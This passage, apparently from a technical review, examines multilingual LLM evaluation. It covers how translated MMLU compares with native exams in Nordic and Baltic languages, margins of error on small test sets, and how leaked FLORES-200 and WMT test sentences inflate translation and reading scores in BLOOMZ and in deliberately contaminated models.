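| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian | 3,600 | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | Estonian | 1,614 | 0.88 | 2.4% | Robust |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 224 | 0.72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
| Citizenship test | Danish | 668 | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 1,292 | 0.51 | 3.5% | None |

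Kendall's τ measures rank agreement and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.89 means the two tests order about 22 pairs differently, and a τ of 0.51 means about 100. The team called the evidence robust if the improvement was significant and persisted when any one model family was left out.

Translated MMLU best predicted scores on native tests whose content overlapped with its own. Skolprov consists of Swedish university entrance questions and licensing exams for doctors, dentists and other health professions, and only 14% of it is culturally sensitive. SwedishFacts covers Swedish people and events, and 98% of it is culturally sensitive. A model's score on translated MMLU did not reliably improve predictions of its SwedishFacts score. But SwedishFacts is also the only test in which models write free answers, so its format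 may explain part of the result.

Translated MMLU can still be useful when a native exam has local content. Human annotators judged 75 of 100 sampled questions from NRK-Quiz, by Norway's public broadcaster, to be culturally sensitive, yet the result for that exam was robust. Perhaps models trained on more text also do better on questions about Norway. In six of the seven cases, the translated score still added information after the team included each model's score on English MMLU, which suggests that it reflects more than knowledge of MMLU's content.

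The high agreement is partly due to which models were compared. A model with 70 billion parameters will beat one with a billion on almost any test, and such pairs push τ up. A developer choosing between two similar models faces a harder comparison. The top five models on translated MMLU and the top five on the native test had only three models in common in Danish, in SwedishFacts and in the Estonian part of INCLUDE.

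### The 224 Estonian questions

INCLUDE consists of untranslated questions from local exams in 44 languages. It has about 197,000 questions, but the version in the comparison had only 224 in Estonian. For a model that scores 60% on those 224 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/224), or 3.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 53.6% to 66.4%.

| Test | Questions | 95% margin at 60% accuracy |
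|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 224 | 6.4 points |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 534 | 4.2 points |
| Exam-ET | 1,614 | 2.4 points |
| Translated MMLU, Estonian | 2,800 | 1.8 points |

Even in a paired comparison, if two models disagree on 15% of the 224 questions, the lead has to reach about 5 points to be significant. Several of the 29 models probably scored closer together than that, so chance could have changed their ranks and lowered the agreement with translated MMLU. Agreement was 0.72 for the Estonian part of INCLUDE and 0.87 for the Lithuanian part, which has more than twice as many questions. The 0.88 agreement for Exam-ET, a larger Estonian set, is also consistent with an effect of sample size. Thellmann and colleagues name the small sample in their exam study as a possible explanation but did not test it. One could test it by repeatedly drawing 224 of the Lithuanian questions and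 measuring how far the agreement falls.

Translated MMLU has the smallest margin of error of the four tests, but it measures accuracy on translated American questions. A user who wants to know how a model handles Estonian history may learn more from 224 local questions, despite their larger margin.

### Which comparisons the scores support

Translated MMLU can support a claim about a gap between languages because the questions are the same in each language. The claim is stronger if a competent speaker has checked the translations, the scoring program reads answers correctly in both languages, and the gap remains under more than one reasonable prompt. Reporting scores on culturally agnostic questions separately shows whether the gap depends on American content.

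These conditions matter for small gaps such as o1's 4.0 points between English and Latvian, which is slightly larger than the 95% margin of 3.6 points for two separate tests of 500 questions. Etori and colleagues found that about 6% of the questions had mistranslated options, such as "Not wrong, wrong" turned into "Not wrong, not wrong", and estimated that these errors added 2 points to the gap. If o1 lost that much to them, the remaining 2 points could be chance. Mistral Large's 31-point gap is far too large for mistranslation or chance to explain.

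Comparing two models' gaps requires fewer assumptions. Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B scored within a point of each other in English, but Llama scored 8 points higher in Latvian. Both models answered the same translated questions, so most of the translation errors cancel out. The conclusion that Llama did better on these Latvian questions is therefore safer than any claim about how much worse either model is in Latvian than in English.

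Native exams can only be used to compare models within the same language. If a model scores 75% on the Lithuanian part of INCLUDE and 60% on the Estonian part, the gap is well outside the margins of error, but the Lithuanian exams may have been easier. Adding more questions would not rule this out, because the two sets have no questions in common.

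## BLOOMZ and the FLORES-200 sentences it was trained on

Most developers don't release their training data, so researchers usually have to look for leaked test items with statistical detectors, which give uncertain answers. BLOOMZ is an exception because BigScience, an open research project that began at Hugging Face, released the model in 2022 with its fine-tuning data, which contains FLORES-200. Researchers can therefore use BLOOMZ to study how leaked translations affect scores.

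### How the sentences got in

In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) created BLOOMZ from BLOOM, a family of models trained on text in 46 human languages. They trained BLOOM further on xP3, a collection of requests paired with correct replies, so that it would follow instructions zero-shot in many languages. Datasets for tasks such as question answering and summarization exist mostly for larger languages. For Twi, a language of Ghana, and several others, the team had only FLORES-200 sentences, which it turned into translation exercises. The team mainly tested BLOOMZ on other tasks, so training on FLORES became a contamination problem only when other people wanted to test BLOOMZ on translation.

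The paper does not list the translation directions, but the sample counts in BigScience's *Dataset Card for xP3* give a good idea of them. Twi has 265,071 samples, and nine other languages, including Fon, Kikuyu, Assamese and Odia, have almost exactly the same number. No language has fewer than 265,063. The two public splits of FLORES-200 contain 2,009 sentences, and the card covers 45 human languages, so each has 44 possible partners. If the team used three wordings of the request for every pair, it would get

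2,009 × 44 × 3 = 265,188

samples per language, which is within 0.05% of the Twi figure. This is a reconstruction, and other combinations are possible. English can't have been the only partner language, though, because the team would then have needed 132 wordings. If the reconstruction is right, xP3 contains both public splits in nearly 2,000 directions, and FLORES makes up about 15% of its 79 million samples.

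BLOOMZ learned only from its errors in predicting the reply, not the request. In a translation exercise, the reply is the reference translation, so every exercise into Tamil trained the model to write a specific Tamil sentence, whatever the source language. Each Tamil sentence may have been the reply in up to 132 exercises.

### Scores in 210 directions

*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ. It used the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 for comparison because no report mentions FLORES in that model's training data. Both models translated the 997 development sentences in all 210 directions between 15 languages, with no solved examples in the prompt. BLOOMZ received each sentence followed by a question asking for a translation, while Llama received chat instructions that fixed the form of the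 reply. This difference in prompts could shift a score, but the gaps in the results reach tens of BLEU points.

Tan and colleagues used BLEU and COMET together to separate memorization from skill. A good translator can get a high COMET score, such as 0.9, with a BLEU score of about 40, because it conveys the meaning in partly different words. A BLEU score of 80 means the output is nearly identical to the reference, which is hard to explain by skill alone.

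| Target languages | BLOOMZ's BLEU | FLORES in its fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese, Malayalam, Odia, Tamil | 40 to 90 | Yes |
| Spanish, Assamese | Up to 50 | Yes |
| Bambara, Fon, Kikuyu | About 0 | Yes |
| Ewe, Maori | About 0 | No |

Llama reached BLEU scores of 30 to 40 only in a few directions, all between well-resourced languages. Its translations could have a COMET score of 0.8 with a BLEU score of little more than 15, whereas BLOOMZ's had a BLEU score of about 35 at the same COMET score. BLOOMZ's output therefore shared many more exact words with the reference for a similar closeness of meaning. The mix of target languages may account for part of that difference, since BLEU isn't comparable between languages.

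The third row of the table is harder to explain. Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu have about as many samples in xP3 as Odia, yet BLOOMZ scored 69.2 from English into Odia and near zero into those three. BLOOM may have seen too little text in them to memorize whole sentences, or BLOOMZ may have generated text in the wrong language. Tan and colleagues did not test either explanation. Whatever the reason, a score near zero does not show that the test sentences were missing from the training data.

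### Other texts in Malayalam, Odia and Tamil

High scores on FLORES could still mean that BLOOMZ simply translates very well into some Indian languages. Tan and colleagues checked this with two other collections of translated text, PMIndia and Mann-ki-Baat. The table gives BLOOMZ's BLEU scores for translation from English.

| Test set | Malayalam | Odia | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | 75.4 | 69.2 | 87.6 |
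| PMIndia | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Mann-ki-Baat | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If BLOOMZ could really translate English into Tamil well enough to score 87.6 on one test, it would not score below 1 on two others. The near-zero scores are probably not a fair measure of its ability either. Muennighoff and colleagues found that BLOOMZ tends to write very short replies, and that forcing it to write longer ones raised its BLEU score on one translation task by 9 points. Correcting for reply length by that much would still leave a gap of about 60 to 80 points. Tan and colleagues give no scores for Llama on these two sets, so it isn't clear how hard they are.

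### One Tamil sentence, many sources

In the xP3 training examples, a memorized Tamil sentence can follow a source in English, Hindi or Twi. At test time, the model may need only enough clues from the source to identify the sentence and write the Tamil from memory. Tan and colleagues call this cross-direction contamination, in which training on one translation direction raises the score in another with the same target language, even though the model was not trained on that second direction.

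BLOOMZ's scores differ by translation direction, as this account predicts. It scores about zero when translating into Bambara, Fon or Kikuyu, but reaches middling BLEU scores when translating from any of them into many other languages. Since it can't write Fon, it probably doesn't read Fon well either, so the middling scores more likely come from memorized text in the target languages.

However, part of this evidence has a simpler explanation. If xP3 contains all the pairs among its languages, as the sample counts suggest, BLOOMZ saw the Fon and Tamil versions of each sentence together and could have memorized the pair. Ewe and Maori are clean tests because xP3 does not include them. BLOOMZ still scored above 10 when translating from these two languages into a few targets, which was better than Llama. The effect is real, but these scores are much lower than the 80 and more that BLOOMZ reached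 in directions it had probably seen.

### Rewording the source

If BLOOMZ could recall a translation only when given the exact source sentence, changing that sentence should prevent the recall. Tan and colleagues changed the source in two ways and kept Tamil as the target language, because BLOOMZ had memorized the Tamil translations most thoroughly.

For the first change, Tan and colleagues used Llama's translations of FLORES sentences. For example, Llama had already translated the Portuguese sentences into Vietnamese, which gave a new Vietnamese version of each sentence with the same meaning but different words. They then had BLOOMZ translate this version into Tamil and scored the output against the original Tamil reference. They did the same with Llama's translations from Assamese and Bambara.

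When Llama translated from Portuguese into English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese or Chinese, its versions had a BLEU overlap of 20 to 50 with the original sentences, and BLOOMZ scored above 60 when translating them into Tamil. With Assamese as the starting point, the overlap fell to between 10 and 20, and BLOOMZ scored 45 to 50. Llama's versions in Odia, Kikuyu and Malayalam shared almost no wording with the originals, but BLOOMZ still scored 20 to 60 when translating from them.

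BLOOMZ's recall largely disappeared when Llama translated from Bambara, which it translates very poorly. In one case, Llama turned a sentence about an airport fire engine into a Vietnamese sentence about a man who saw a woman walking down the street. Nothing in that translation identifies the original, so it's unsurprising that BLOOMZ did not produce the memorized Tamil.

For the second change, Llama rephrased the source sentence within its own language. These paraphrases stayed closer to the original wording than the translated versions did, but BLOOMZ recalled less from them. The figures for Vietnamese are:

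| Source given to BLOOMZ | Overlap with the original Vietnamese (BLEU) | Score into Tamil (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's translation from Portuguese | 30.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama's paraphrase of the Vietnamese | 62.6 | 62.2 |

Tan and colleagues reported an advantage of 20 to 30 points for the translated versions across the five languages they compared, compared with 17 here. Something in the source other than its wording must therefore trigger the memory. Perhaps translations trigger it more often because they keep every detail in roughly the original order, whereas a paraphrase may drop or rearrange some.

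BLOOMZ's score of 79 BLEU from a clumsy Vietnamese sentence into Tamil is evidence of memorization because it means the model reproduced most of one human translator's exact wording. A high score after rewording does not prove memorization by itself, since a good translator should also give much the same output for two sentences with the same meaning.

Rewording a contaminated benchmark can leave scores inflated. Paraphrasing the FLORES source sentences would have lowered BLOOMZ's score for translation into Tamil somewhat, but left it far above what the model could achieve on new text.

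### Changing the names

Tan and colleagues noticed that Llama's poor translations often kept the names and numbers even where the rest was wrong. They suspected that these details were the trigger and tested the idea in English, French, Portuguese, Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese. A program marked the names, dates and numbers in each sentence, and the team corrected its mistakes by hand. Another model, Aya Expanse 8B, generated replacements and translated them into the six languages. About 640 FLORES sentences contained something to replace. One describes a Brazilian player who has appeared in 53 matches and scored 24 goals, and its altered version describes an Argentine with 78 matches and 19 goals.

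The scoring complicates the result. Tan and colleagues compared every output with the original reference, which still has the Brazilian and the old numbers, so even a perfect translation of the altered sentence loses points. Suppose that the target language is English and the translator matches the reference in every word except the three replacements. The reference has 22 words, counting punctuation, and the three changes break 6 of its 21 two-word runs, 9 of its 20 three-word runs and 11 of its 19 four-word runs:

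(19/22 × 15/21 × 11/20 × 8/19)^(1/4) = (1/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.615

A flawless translator's score on this sentence would therefore drop from 100 to 61.5. A model that ignored the new names and reproduced the memorized sentence would still score 100. Only a model that could no longer recall the sentence because of the new names would lose more than the flawless translator, since it would have to rely on its ability to translate.

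| Change to the source | BLOOMZ's loss (BLEU points) | Llama's loss (BLEU points) |
|---|---|---|
| One name or number replaced | 5 to 10 | About 5 |
| All names and numbers replaced | 10 to 20 | About 10, up to 15 in some directions |

Llama's drop in score roughly measures how much the mismatch with the old reference lowers the score of a model that has not memorized the text. Any effect of memorization should therefore appear in the difference between the two models' drops, which is between 0 and 5 points for one replacement and up to about 10 for all of them. But BLOOMZ started from higher scores, so it had more matching word sequences to lose, and that alone could explain the difference.

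Tan and colleagues nevertheless recommend replacing names as an effective way to probe for memorization. Their data support the weaker conclusion that names may be one of several triggers. BLOOMZ kept most of its score after all the names had changed, and the translation directions ranked in roughly the same order by score, so something else in the sentences must also have triggered the memorized text.

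A better version of the test would also put the new names into the reference. An uncontaminated model would then lose almost nothing, while a model that repeated the old sentence would lose points. Evaluators could also count how often the output contains a name that is no longer in the source. An output that mentions the Brazilian when the source has an Argentine is direct evidence of recall, even without a BLEU score. Both versions would still be noisy because a new name can require different grammatical endings elsewhere in the sentence, as Tan and colleagues also mention.

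### Giving Llama the same sentences

BLOOMZ and Llama differ in much more than their exposure to FLORES, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the leak. To create a controlled case, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on FLORES sentences until it had memorized them heavily. They used English and ten other languages, and trained only on translation into or out of English, which covered 20 of the 110 possible directions. The model was not trained to translate French into Tamil, for example, although it had seen both the French and the Tamil sentences.

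BLEU rose in most of the 90 unseen directions, by up to 16 points. The exceptions were mainly translations into Vietnamese and Swahili, where scores fell for most source languages. Vietnamese and Swahili worked as well as other languages when they were the source. Xhosa similarly had low scores as a target and normal scores as a source. This again suggests that performance depends on the target language rather than the source.

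Among the directions Llama trained on, gains were much larger into English than out of it. This may be because each English sentence in the training data was the target for ten source languages, while each Tamil sentence was the target only for English. Over three passes, the model would have been trained to produce each English sentence 30 times and each Tamil sentence 3 times.

COMET moved the other way. It fell in every direction except those into Maori and Xhosa, where Llama's translations had been so poor that they could hardly get worse. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized some sentences at the expense of the rest. An invented case shows how this can raise one score and lower the other. Suppose that the output for each sentence first shares 10% of its four-word runs with the reference and gets a COMET score of 0.80. After the fine-tuning, the model copies 15% of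 the references exactly, with a COMET score of 0.95. It translates the other 85% worse, with 6% of the runs and 0.75. If the sentences are equally long, the averages become:

Four-word runs: 0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 6% ≈ 20%

COMET: 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.78

BLEU, which measures matching runs of words, doubles, while average COMET, which estimates closeness of meaning, falls. A developer who looked only at BLEU would conclude that the model had improved at translating language pairs it had not been trained on. A rise in BLEU with a fall in COMET is therefore a useful warning sign of contamination, but contamination does not always produce this pattern, since BLOOMZ scored high on both.

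Fine-tuning on any translations of news and travel text might improve Llama's BLEU on similar text without memorization. Tan and colleagues do not report testing the fine-tuned model on FLORES sentences it had not trained on, which would have measured this effect. The fall in COMET makes a general improvement unlikely, but some of the 16 points could come from learning the style of FLORES. Fine-tuning at the end of training may also work differently from a leak during pre-training, which Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) studied in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* by deliberately adding test sentences.

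Tan and colleagues advise evaluators to check for contamination across translation directions whenever a benchmark has the same sentences in many languages. A list of the directions in a model's training data is not enough to rule out contamination in the others. If developers trained a model on the benchmark's English to Tamil translations, its scores from Maori to Tamil are suspect too.

### The same passages in Belebele

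Fine-tuning on both public splits of FLORES-200 would also have exposed BLOOMZ to nearly all of Belebele's passages. Bandarkar and colleagues included BLOOMZ's scores in their results table with a note about its "unfair advantage", but left the model out of their analysis.

It isn't clear how large that advantage is. BLOOMZ had seen the passages only as isolated sentences in translation exercises, without Belebele's questions. The prompt also includes the passage, which contains the answer, so a model that reads English well gains little from having memorized an English passage about insects. It still has to work out how wing folding relates to hiding spaces.

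The leak could help more in a language that the model reads badly, such as Yoruba. The xP3 exercises would have linked each sentence of the same passage in Yoruba to its English, French and Portuguese versions. When tested on the Yoruba passage, BLOOMZ might draw on what it learned from the English version and answer questions about a text it could not otherwise follow. Its score would then overstate how well it reads new Yoruba text. The help would be incomplete, since the question and the four options would still be new Yoruba text.

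Bandarkar and colleagues' zero-shot results, all with English instructions, can't settle the matter:

| Model | English | Average over 122 variants | Variants at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 79.6% | 43.2% | 28.7% |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 58.6% | 34.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama 2 chat 70B | 78.8% | 41.5% | 27.0% |

BLOOMZ did slightly better than a chat model about ten times its size. But BLOOM was trained on much more non-English text than Llama 2, and xP3 contains many multiple-choice and reading exercises, so BLOOMZ would probably have beaten the small Llama 2 model even without the leak. Its lead over that model was 21 points in English, where the leaked passages should help least, and 9 points on average. This suggests the reading exercises account for much of the lead. The average is weak evidence, however, because it includes many languages that neither model can read and many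 that are not in xP3.

None of the work discussed here measures what the leaked passages add to a Belebele score. One could measure this by fine-tuning BLOOM twice, once on all of xP3 and once without the FLORES exercises, and comparing the two models' scores in each language. Using the smaller BLOOM models would reduce the compute needed. But the FLORES exercises also provide training in some languages, and for Twi they are the only fine-tuning data, so removing them could lower scores for reasons other than the leak. Replacing them with the same number of translated sentences from another source would better isolate the leak's effect.

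Researchers can't run this experiment on closed models such as GPT-3.5, which had the highest zero-shot average in the Belebele paper, 51.1%. Bandarkar and colleagues assumed that OpenAI had not trained it on FLORES but acknowledged that they could not verify this.

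## What happened when test sentences were added to pre-training on purpose

At the end of its training, BLOOMZ was fine-tuned on the FLORES-200 sentences as translation exercises. Test sentences can also leak into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of mostly web text. A sentence leaked there is a tiny part of the data, and the model then continues training on other text. Measuring how such a leak changes a score requires two models that differ only in the leak. Kocyigit and colleagues built such pairs for translation.

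### A clean model and its contaminated copies

The team pre-trained one model with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on the same 325 billion tokens. About 60% of the tokens were English text, 35% were text in eight other languages and 5% were translated sentence pairs. The test sentences the team chose to leak came from WMT'23, the 2023 test set of a machine translation competition that publishes new test sentences every year.

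The experiment needed 42 contaminated versions of each model, and training each one from the beginning would have taken too much computation. The team instead saved each clean model partway through training and continued training copies on the same data, with test sentences replacing a few of the ordinary examples. This cut the computation by more than half. It also made each contaminated model identical to its clean counterpart up to the point where the copy was made, which removed much of the random variation between training runs.

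| What varied | Settings |
|---|---|
| Part of the sentence pair | Source only, target only, or both together in the format of the test |
| Time of the leak | 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread evenly from 30% to 90% |
| Copies of each item | 1, 10 or 100 |

### 900 matches in FLORES-200

To avoid testing the clean model on items from its training data, the team first searched that data for every run of eight tokens in the test sets. They extended each match as far as possible and counted an item as contaminated if the longest match covered more than 70% of its source or its target. They removed these items from the tests and left the training data unchanged.

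The search removed 681 WMT'23 items (6.7%) and left 9,491. Most of the removed items matched on one side only. The few that matched on both sides were mainly stock phrases, such as a line referring readers to a privacy policy.

The team also used FLORES, for translation into English from Achinese (in Arabic script), Wolof and Yoruba. The search removed 900 of the 3,036 items (30%), leaving 2,136. The original total is three times the 1,012 sentences in the public test split. All three directions share the same English sentences, and the team had put no text in the three source languages into the training data, so the matches were probably almost all in English. If so, the search found about 300 of the 1,012 English sentences, and each match removed one item per language.

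About three in ten of the English test sentences in FLORES appear nearly word for word in a sample of public web corpora. This is expected because the English sentences were online before the benchmark existed, and it doesn't show that the translations leaked too. The sample covered only about a sixth of the 2 trillion tokens available, so a model trained on all of them would probably have seen more of the test sentences. The overlap is a source-only leak when testing translation from English and a target-only leak when testing translation into English.

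### One side of the pair or both

The table shows how many BLEU points the contaminated models gained over the clean ones on WMT'23 when the leak came 90% of the way through training. Each figure is an average over the 13 translation directions the paper lists.

| Copies | 8B, source only | 8B, target only | 8B, both sides | 1B, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
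| 10 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 | +3.4 |
| 100 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +14.6 | +5.2 |

Leaking only one side of a sentence pair had almost no effect on scores, even with 100 copies, but leaking both sides raised them a lot, and more copies raised them further. Across conditions, the inflation from two-sided leaks reached about 30 points for the 8B model and about 9 for the 1B model, and on average it was 2.5 times as large for the 8B model.

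Contamination can make a small model score about as well as a larger one, or better. In English-to-Russian translation, the 1B model pre-trained with 100 copies of the test sentences scored 19.2, while the clean 8B model scored 15.4. In German-to-English translation, the contaminated 1B model scored 32.1 and the clean 8B model scored 33.6.

Each condition ran once, with one initialization and one order of the training data. The source-only runs give an idea of the remaining noise. With 100 copies, their average change was close to zero, but changes in individual directions ranged from −1.9 to +1.7 points. In any one direction, a gain of 2 points from a single two-sided copy is therefore hard to tell from noise. The average gain is better evidence, since scores rose in 12 of the 13 directions.

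Equal gains in BLEU don't mean equal gains in quality, so ratios between gains should be interpreted cautiously. The clean 8B model averaged 22.5 BLEU and the clean 1B model 15.2. With 100 copies of the test sentences added, the 8B model's gain was 2.8 times as large as the 1B model's in points, but 1.9 times as large as a percentage of the clean score. Larger models gained more by either measure.

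### Memorization or better translation

Test sentences with professional translations are good training material, so part of the gain could be a real improvement. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with WMT'24, the next year's test set, from which they had also removed 162 items that overlapped with the training data. A model that has become a better translator should gain on both tests, while a model that has only memorized WMT'23 should gain on WMT'23 alone. These are the gains of the 8B model after 100 late copies of both sides:

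| Direction | Gain on WMT'23 (leaked) | Gain on WMT'24 (not leaked) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.6 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| English to Russian | 12.2 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 18.3 | 2.9 | 15.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 17.0 | 2.2 | 14.8 |

Most of the gain on WMT'23 was memorization. The real improvement in translation was probably at most the 2 to 4 points gained on WMT'24, because that gain also includes practice with the test's prompt format. The effect of repetition also points to memorization. From English to German, going from 1 copy to 10 to 100 raised the WMT'23 gain from 3.4 to 9.7 to 16.6 points, but the WMT'24 gain only from 1.1 to 1.9 to 2.1. After ten copies, more repetition helped the model remember the sentences but barely improved its translation.

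The team repeated the analysis with MetricX, a trained metric like COMET on which lower is better. With 100 late copies, the 8B model's average over the 13 directions improved from 5.8 to 3.6. By contrast, when Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on FLORES, its BLEU rose while its COMET scores mostly fell. A leak in pre-training may therefore lack the warning sign of BLEU improving while a trained metric gets worse.

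### When the leak happens

An early leak raised scores sharply, but the gain faded. In German-to-English translation, the clean 8B model finished at 33.6. When the model saw 100 copies of the test sentences 30% of the way through training, its score jumped to about 70, then dropped to about 40 some 100,000 training steps later. The same leak at the 90% point caused a smaller jump but a higher final score, 47.6. Copies spread evenly through training caused no jump and led to the highest final scores, probably because the model kept seeing the sentences. Evenly spread copies are the most realistic case because developers shuffle their training data.

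Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, got similar results in English by inserting test questions and other texts up to 256 times. Their 1B model retained nothing from texts it saw only in the first quarter of training. But it retained texts from the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run, which disagrees with the translation result. The difference may arise because the translation study's late leak came at the 90% point, leaving a tenth of training for the memory to fade, whereas Hubble's last quarter ran to the end.

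Memorization also depends on how much other text is in the training data. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the 8B model memorized less in the longer run at the same number of copies. Larger models memorized with fewer copies. Developers of leading models use both more parameters and more text, which have opposite effects on memorization, and these experiments don't show which effect is larger at that scale.

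Researchers disagree on whether more training can completely erase a leak. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 1.6 billion parameters with up to 144 copies of leaked items, and found that models can forget the items as training continues. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still significant after further training on five times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter.

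Score inflation from contamination can fade during further pre-training and return after fine-tuning. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four models of up to 4 billion parameters another 25 billion tokens of pre-training each. For the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of two test sets, one of school mathematics and one of programming. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. After both were fine-tuned on clean practice problems, the contaminated models scored about 2 to 4 points higher in nearly all cases.

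With ordinary fine-tuning on solved examples, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also did slightly better on similar tests that had not leaked. A gap of 2 to 4 points is small for tests of this size, since sampling error alone can make two separate scores near 50% differ by up to about 4 points on the 1,319 mathematics problems. The evidence is mainly that the gap appeared repeatedly across models. The translation study stopped after pre-training, so the gap might also return after chat training in its early-leak models, which looked clean.

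### Why BLOOMZ could recall its targets

Target-only leaks added about 1 point in pre-training, yet Tan and colleagues attributed BLOOMZ's inflated FLORES scores to memorized target sentences. The two findings are compatible because "target side" means different things in the two studies. In the pre-training study, a target-only leak is a bare Czech or German sentence, with no source and no sign that it is a translation. The model may memorize it, but nothing in the test prompt cues it unless the model's own translation happens to begin with the same words. The small gains from 100 copies are consistent with this, averaging 1.5 points for translation out of English and 0.8 into English. Source-only leaks added nothing.

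BLOOMZ's translation exercises instead paired each Tamil sentence with many source sentences, so a new source sentence with the same meaning could also prompt the model to produce it. The exercises also made up a far larger share of BLOOMZ's fine-tuning data than leaked test sentences do of pre-training data. BLOOMZ mainly memorized the Tamil sentences, but it needed the pairs to learn how to retrieve them from a source sentence.

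Another test by Kocyigit and colleagues supports this account. Translation benchmarks often store each language in its own file, so a crawler may collect the source and target texts separately. The team inserted sources and targets as separate texts, once each, 90% of the way through training. This raised scores more than inserting targets alone, and the increase was larger when both texts were in the same training batch. Pairs in the test's own format still raised scores the most. The extra gain from separate texts was larger in the 8B model, which suggests that a bigger model can partly match sources to targets on its own.

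Scores can also rise when a target sentence leaks with a different source. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) studied translation of ancient Egyptian into German, where recipes repeat formulas such as "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked"), which occurs 87 times in the training data. In one test item, the Egyptian had no overlap with any training text, but the German appeared in the training data word for word. Five models scored 29 to 47 BLEU points higher on contaminated items than on clean ones. Some of that gap must come from the items themselves, because short, formulaic sentences are easier to translate.

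Putting Tamil targets into pre-training with French sources only, and then testing translation from English, would settle the matter. None of the work discussed here includes this experiment. Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning of Llama is the closest.

Rewording a test item does not always remove the effect of a leak. BLOOMZ often recalled a sentence even after Tan and colleagues had reworded the source. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that rewording did remove the effect in models of up to 344 million parameters. With about 100 copies of a set of competition mathematics problems in the training data, accuracy on those problems rose sharply, but accuracy on reworded versions stayed close to zero, as in models trained without the problems. Those models were very small and had seen each problem in only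 one wording, while BLOOMZ had seen each Tamil sentence after many different sources.

### Which languages gain from a leak

Kocyigit and colleagues also leaked the FLORES sentences in Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba with their English translations. The 8B model's scores into English barely moved:

| Source language | Clean model | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achinese | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
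| Yoruba | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Wolof | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Even right after the leak, scores rose by only 1 to 3 points. The model probably couldn't process the source sentences well enough to distinguish them. Trouble storing the target sentences is a less likely explanation, since they were in English, the model's strongest language, and it should have been able to store them. The result covers three languages and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might need less text in a language before a leak has an effect.

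Among the languages in the training data, the gain from contamination did not simply grow with the amount of text in each language. The table shows the 8B model's results translating from English, first when trained without the test sentences and then when 100 copies of both the source and target sentences were added late in pre-training.

| Target language | Web text (billion tokens) | Clean BLEU | Contaminated BLEU | Gain |
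|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 56.0 | 15.4 | 27.6 | 12.2 |
| German | 30.5 | 31.0 | 47.6 | 16.6 |
| Czech | 5.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 22.2 |
| Ukrainian | 3.6 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 18.3 |
| Hebrew | 1.4 | 18.3 | 33.6 | 15.3 |

Hebrew gained more than Russian despite having a fortieth of the text. Gains were also larger when translating out of English than into it, although the clean model did better into English. A model seems to need some ability in a language before it can benefit from leaked test sentences, and then gains most where it still translates badly.

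Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between languages as well as between models. If a whole parallel benchmark leaks, scores rise in the languages a model partly knows and stay very low in those it doesn't know, so the gap between Czech and Yoruba looks wider than it is. Gaps also shift among supported languages. The clean 8B model scored 5.0 BLEU points higher translating from Hebrew into English than from German into English, a direction in which BLEU comparisons are somewhat safer. With 100 copies of the test sentences added to pre-training, the lead was 12.4 points.

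A leak can also hide a difference between languages. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English-French models with a clean version, called Pepper, and a version trained on benchmark test sets, called Garlic. These are their five-shot scores:

| Model | Belebele, English | Belebele, French | MMLU, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, clean | 70.4% | 73.9% | 52.0% |
| 8B, contaminated | 80.2% | 77.4% | 64.9% |
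| 24B, clean | 69.6% | 74.1% | 52.2% |
| 24B, contaminated | 84.8% | 84.1% | 79.8% |

The clean 24B model scored 4.5 points higher on reading French than on reading English, while the contaminated one did about equally well in both. The clean 8B model also did better in French, but the contaminated one did better in English. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points on 900 questions, so this reversal is uncertain, but a reader would not guess from the contaminated scores that the clean models did better in French.

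### Larger models and accidental leaks

The 24B Gaperon model is the largest in these deliberate-leak studies. Its MMLU score rose by 27.5 points, compared with 12.8 for the 8B model. That fits the finding that larger models memorize more, but the 24B model also trained on half as much text (2 trillion tokens against 4 trillion), so its leaked test data was less diluted, which could explain part of the difference. None of the work discussed here repeats the translation experiment with a model above 8 billion parameters.

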